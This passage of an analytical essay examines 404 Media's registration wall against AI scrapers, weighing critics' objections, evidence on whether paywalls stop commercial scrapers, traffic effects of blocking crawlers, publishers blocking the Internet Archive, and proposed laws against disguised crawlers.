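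Some publishers have lucrative deals with AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. It later reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. That is a large sum for articles the Times has already published, but only about 1 percent of its revenue.

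These amounts weaken Koebler's warning about dependence. A company that gets 1 percent of its revenue from Amazon can afford to lose it. His warning applies more to a struggling publisher that uses the money to cover its payroll, because the AI company may not renew the contract, especially if courts have by then ruled that it can use the articles for free. That is a good reason to avoid building a budget around a deal, but not to turn one down. A site as small as 404 Media may be unlikely to face this choice, since the largest known payments have gone to companies with huge archives and the means to sue.

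### Journalism that readers know is human

Koebler wrote in July 2025 that the only AI-related strategy that makes sense for publishers is to make it obvious to readers that people do the reporting, and to ask for support on those grounds. In his December 2024 essay on platform independence, he had already described how 404 Media does this, writing that its founders show readers who they are and how they report, don't hide their perspective, and are open about the problems of their business. He said this had made people trust their reporting more.

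The essay also predicted that companies replacing writers with AI or publishing the same stories as everyone else would continue to struggle, while those investing in journalism "not easily replicated by machines" would earn trust and subscriptions. But 404 Media's own experience with article spinners showed that a machine can rewrite even a yearlong investigation once it is public. The machine couldn't find the sources or get the story first, and it couldn't easily copy the readers' relationship with the reporters, which is what Koebler wants publishers to sell.

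404 Media reports that the strategy is working. The founders started with $1,000 each. In their August 2025 anniversary post, they said they were relieved that publishing good articles and asking people to pay "still works." They could now consider whether to grow, not only whether they could survive. Over the previous year, they had added a weekly science newsletter by Becky Ferreira, regular reporting by Matthew Gault, and part-time help with social media. They had also paid a lawyer to fight off the Texas attorney general's subpoena for their sources. But the business was still very small. Maiberg handled customer support, and Koebler packed and mailed the merchandise.

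In August 2026, Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, "Three years in, it is extremely working." 404 Media then sold out two anniversary events in New York.

None of these posts gives revenue, profit or the number of subscribers, so outsiders can't tell how well the company is doing. It has lasted three years and expanded a little during a bad period for the news business. But there is no way to separate the appeal of visibly human journalism from the appeal of the scoops, which led to lawsuits and congressional inquiries. The company also sells ads and merchandise, so not all of its income comes from subscriptions.

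The founders also started with a reputation, an advantage that most new publications lack. In *We Are Going to Be Okay*, 404 Media says of their decision to leave corporate media that "people already knew what we were capable of." They had built that reputation at Motherboard, where Vice paid their salaries. A reporter who starts today without a following could be just as open and human and still struggle to find enough paying readers, particularly if fewer people arrive through search.

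## Objections to the wall and the points in dispute

Most people who object to walls like 404 Media's share the site's dislike of how AI companies behave. They complain that a barrier against machines also hinders people, archives and useful software.

### Barriers that stop people too

Molly White, who has worked on freely licensed projects for more than a decade, argues in *Fighting bots is fighting humans* that a website can't just admit people and refuse bots, because it is hard to tell them apart. In practice, she writes, keeping bots out means putting a barrier in front of everyone, such as a CAPTCHA, a paywall or a request for personal data. Any barrier will let in some bots and block some people, and the site's owner can only choose how strict to make it. White accepts some defenses and protects her own site from attacks that flood it with traffic, but she fears that news outlets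 will go "too far in the anti-human direction." She is writing about the general practice and doesn't mention 404 Media.

Ben Werdmuller, responding to White in a post also called *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, writes that 404 Media's wall "isn't a great experience for anyone" and doubts that a publisher can sustain it. He thinks it is fair to refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt, and he objects to AI training because very large companies are taking work from people who often live "on a shoestring." He is less sure about a program that fetches a page to answer one person's question, and would let it through if it counts as a kind of browser.

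Werdmuller sympathizes somewhat with the reasons for the wall. Commenting on 404 Media's announcement, he wrote that the threat of AI spam sites rewriting anything free "could be the death of the open web." He wanted search engines to stop rewarding the copies.

His doubt about the long run hasn't proved correct so far. The wall is still up after almost three years, and 404 Media says its business is working, though it publishes no figures. His complaint about the experience is harder to answer.

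### Closing the web to machines

In *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (September 2025), Mike Masnick, who founded the technology policy site Techdirt, accepts that some site owners may reasonably block crawlers that collect text for training. But he is alarmed by the blocking of tools that open a page because a person asked them to. He uses an AI editing tool, Lex, to check his drafts against the articles he cites, and it won't open stories from *The New York Times* and NBC News. He worries that the same reasoning could be used to block software that reads pages aloud to people with poor sight. He also expects the biggest technology companies to gain an advantage, because they can afford licensing deals and most researchers, small businesses and individual users can't.

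The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar case against proposed technical standards. One proposal would let crawlers prove their identity cryptographically. EFF fears that sites would then admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay. EFF accepts that AI crawlers can slow a site down or knock it offline, and it calls many of the publishers' economic anxieties understandable.

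Neither Masnick nor EFF mentions 404 Media, and their point about money hardly applies to it, since registration is free. Their point about machines is relevant, because a tool like Lex or a researcher's crawler would presumably get only the opening paragraphs of an article unless someone logs in for it.

In *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* (2025), Nick Heer replied to Masnick that access control is part of the open web. Open protocols often include ways to log in, and robots.txt is an open standard. Sites on the open web can charge people for access, and Heer sees no reason they shouldn't charge robots too. He blames publishers' distrust on AI companies, which took what they wanted without permission or payment, in some cases from collections of pirated books. Publishers therefore have little reason to trust that an article fetched for one reader won't end up in training data.

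Heer's experience with Perplexity, an AI search engine, gives this some support. In 2024, Robb Knight found that Perplexity used an undisclosed user agent to summarize pages on sites that had blocked it. Heer's tests produced summaries that were hours or days out of date, which suggested that users' questions hadn't prompted the visits. Perplexity's chief executive denied wrongdoing and blamed an outside company's crawler. Masnick is right that reading one page for one person differs from bulk scraping, but a site owner often can't tell which is happening.

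Heer shares Masnick's worry about a divided web and cites 404 Media as an example. He writes that "a cynical person" might see its wall as "a convenient excuse to collect ever-important email addresses," and that he can't disprove this. The founders said openly that they wanted the addresses, but it is harder to know whether they would have put up the wall if nobody had been copying their articles.

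### Does a wall keep AI out?

Some evidence suggests that paywalls don't reliably keep scrapers out. Waugh (2025), in *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*, reports that outside companies gather articles for AI developers and that some boast of getting past paywalls. His employer, the trade publication Press Gazette, used third-party scraping software to reach articles on paywalled sites, including the *Financial Times*.

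Waugh also describes an experiment by Human, a security firm that sells protection against bots. Its researchers set up decoy websites and tried to get AI systems to scrape them. The AI companies' own crawlers never visited the sites, yet the systems still returned their content, and the logs contained signs of commercial scraping services. Human called the results preliminary. Bryan Becker, a researcher at the firm, said paywalls are "trivial to bypass" and that he doubts they slow any scrapers.

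A later test suggests he was exaggerating. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) describes running commercial scrapers against 30 publishers' sites, some of them paywalled. Some scrapers returned the full text of paywalled articles, but in three cases they failed completely. A paywall can therefore block at least some of the services TollBit tried. TollBit doesn't say how many of the 30 sites had paywalls, so the scrapers' failure rate against paywalls can't be calculated.

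The latest edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, includes comments from Jonathan Roberts, the chief innovation officer of the publisher People Inc. In *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, Pachal (2026) cites Roberts' admission that even his company, which blocks aggressively, can't stop every disguised scraper, and concludes that smaller publishers shouldn't build a strategy around keeping bots out. After the column ran, Roberts told Pachal that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI declare their crawlers, which aren't the disguised scrapers he meant. Pachal agreed, and allowed that disguised scrapers may be a small part of the total.

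TollBit sells access controls, so it gains if publishers believe that their defenses let bots through. Its sample of nearly 4,000 publishers is large but may not be typical. Digiday reports that TollBit's mix of customers could explain some of its findings about European publishers, and that Cloudflare's data don't show bots hitting European sites harder than North American ones.

None of these tests involved a registration wall like 404 Media's. A free account is easier to get than a paid one, so there is no obvious reason for a registration wall to stop a determined scraper better than a paywall does. It also adds little protection against GPTBot or ClaudeBot, which mostly obey robots.txt, though it still helps against crawlers that nobody has listed.

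The wall may do more against spam sites than against AI companies, because the price of scraping matters more to them. TollBit says advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or $9 for 400 articles. That is trivial for an AI company, but Examiner.com, a site that copies articles, got fewer than 1,000 visits from its roughly 400 stories, and the ads on those visits might not earn $9.

404 Media could settle much of this by testing its wall. It could use a TollBit tool that runs commercial scrapers against a publisher's own pages. It could also publish a dummy article with invented facts below the sign-up prompt and see whether chatbots repeat them.

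### What does it cost in readers?

In February 2024, Barber and Guaglione compared 404 Media with Politico EU, which had instead made its website easier for crawlers to read by reorganizing it into more sections and subsections. Max Leroy, Politico EU's vice president for product and design, hoped that its articles would show up in search results and chatbots' answers. Readers could find Politico EU that way before they reached its membership paywall. Its owner, Axel Springer, already had a licensing deal with OpenAI.

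Melissa Chowning, a consultant who helps publishers build audiences, told Digiday that the two approaches probably reflected different business models. 404 Media depends on subscriptions and has more to lose if people can get its articles elsewhere. She also warned that readers would have a harder time finding its work. Yoram Wurmser, an analyst at eMarketer, thought the wall could help 404 Media because a publisher that withholds its articles has more leverage in licensing talks.

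Digiday said at the time that it was not yet clear how much Politico EU would gain. TollBit later reported that AI applications supplied only 0.12 percent of publishers' referral traffic (visits through links on other services) in the second half of 2025, while Google supplied 80.5 percent. Among publishers without licensing deals, the click-through rate from AI platforms fell from 0.8 percent to 0.27 percent. Being easy for a chatbot to read seems to bring in few visitors, though it may still make a publication better known.

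Blocking AI crawlers may have a downside too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), a working paper revised in April 2026, studies 30 large newspaper sites, most of which blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point. Because the sites began blocking in different weeks, the researchers could compare each site's traffic after it started with traffic over the same weeks at sites that hadn't yet blocked or never did.

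Over the six weeks after a site began blocking, it had about 7 percent fewer visits than the comparison predicted. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was statistically significant by the usual standard. Data from a panel of US households, the source that best isolates human readers, were compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 percent to a gain of 2 percent. Zhao and Berman found no similar drop when they assigned false blocking dates at random, which makes a coincidence less likely.

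The loss was also limited. It was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks, and there was no sign of it among sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, though estimates for smaller sites are less reliable. Zhao and Berman favor the explanation that AI tools mention publishers that block AI crawlers less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. Such a quick effect would be surprising, because blocking a crawler doesn't remove a newspaper's articles from models already trained on them.

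We can learn little about 404 Media's wall from the study, because readers never see a line in robots.txt, while a registration wall interrupts every new visitor who wants to finish an article. The wall could easily drive away more people than blocking crawlers does, but it could also turn some of those who stay into subscribers. A good test would be to show the sign-up prompt to a random half of new visitors and compare how many in each half came back or paid over the following months. Few newsrooms of 404 Media's size could easily run such a test. Chowning said that most publishers have no team to measure the effect of different crawlers and have to make "a gut-level decision."

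### Who bears the side effects?

The clearest harm to third parties is to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine has stored copies of web pages since 1996. Publishers fear that AI companies blocked from their sites will collect their articles from the Archive instead. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports that *The New York Times* said it blocked the Archive's crawler because the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access" to its content, including to AI companies. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and Reddit have also restricted it.

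By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count cited in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Many of the sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners, so a few companies made the decision for many towns.

There is little public evidence that AI companies use the Archive this way. When *The Guardian* imposed its limits, it had not documented any AI scraping through the Archive, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says it has controls to prevent large-scale extraction (Fortune, 2026). But Waugh cites a report that AI bots have reached paywalled stories through internet archives, among other places. The Archive's server logs could show how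 much automated copying gets past its controls, and AI companies could say whether they have trained on its copies.

The harm to reporters is easier to see. B.J. Mendelson edits *The Monroe Gazette*, a newsletter covering part of New York State where many local outlets have closed or barely function. He wrote in a petition signed by more than 200 journalists that his work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Archive's copies of those outlets' old articles.

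404 Media's wall raises the same archiving problem on a smaller scale. The Internet Archive's crawler has no account, so it probably gets only what a logged-out visitor gets. If 404 Media closed, the full articles might be lost to the public. Koebler wrote in 2024 that blocking all crawlers can cut off archiving tools, but neither he nor 404 Media appears to have taken a public position on publishers blocking the Internet Archive.

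A publisher could keep its wall and still have a library preserve the work behind it. The Archive and two journalism organizations have begun training newsrooms to preserve their own work, starting with 33 outlets and aiming for 300 by the end of 2027.

### Laws against disguised crawlers

Several bills in 2026 would shift more of the responsibility to crawler operators. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, explain that a crawler visiting a news site would have to give an accurate user agent, name the company behind it and disclose every use its operator might make of the content. Deploying a crawler that didn't comply would be illegal if it burdened the site or harmed it economically. The state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The act would probably cover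 404 Media, since a publication needs only 1,000 monthly readers in New York and doesn't have to be based there.

In mid-October, the bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) had said she was unlikely to act before the November election.

The "bad bots" bill in Congress, formally the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would cover more than news sites. Two Republicans and a Democrat introduced it in the House in July. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote it, according to AdExchanger. The bill would prohibit bots from misrepresenting their identity or posing as human users in connection with generative AI services, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of its sponsors. Stan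 (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, puts the maximum fine at $53,000 per violation. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, reports that a similar UK bill is unlikely to become law without the government's support.

Some critics of walls also oppose these laws. EFF joined a group of 18 civil society organizations that asked Hochul to veto the New York bill. The groups object that publishers could use subpoenas to unmask a crawler's operator without first showing any wrongdoing. EFF also argues that anonymous crawling serves the public. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary browsers to investigate whether Amazon favored its own products in search results.

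That example is weaker than it looks because the New York bill wouldn't apply to Amazon, which isn't a news site. The federal bill is broader, but its sponsors tie the ban on posing as a human to generative AI. EFF's concern applies more directly to researchers who study news sites.

The Internet Archive (2026) also asked for a veto, arguing that the problem is excessive scraping, whether or not the scraper identifies itself. It pointed out that a law covering only news sites would do nothing for Wikipedia. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that companies could be liable without knowing they had broken the law. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill doesn't say what counts as a single violation, and that a user agent may be technically unable to hold everything a crawler would have to disclose.

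Unlike a wall, a disclosure law doesn't require readers to do anything. It would also ease the problem Koebler described in 2024, when site owners were trying to block crawlers whose names they didn't know. But the New York bill, as Martinez and colleagues describe it, requires crawlers only to identify themselves, not to leave when a site refuses them. An anonymous spam operator overseas may ignore it. And 404 Media would still want its readers' email addresses, so it might keep the wall even if the law worked.
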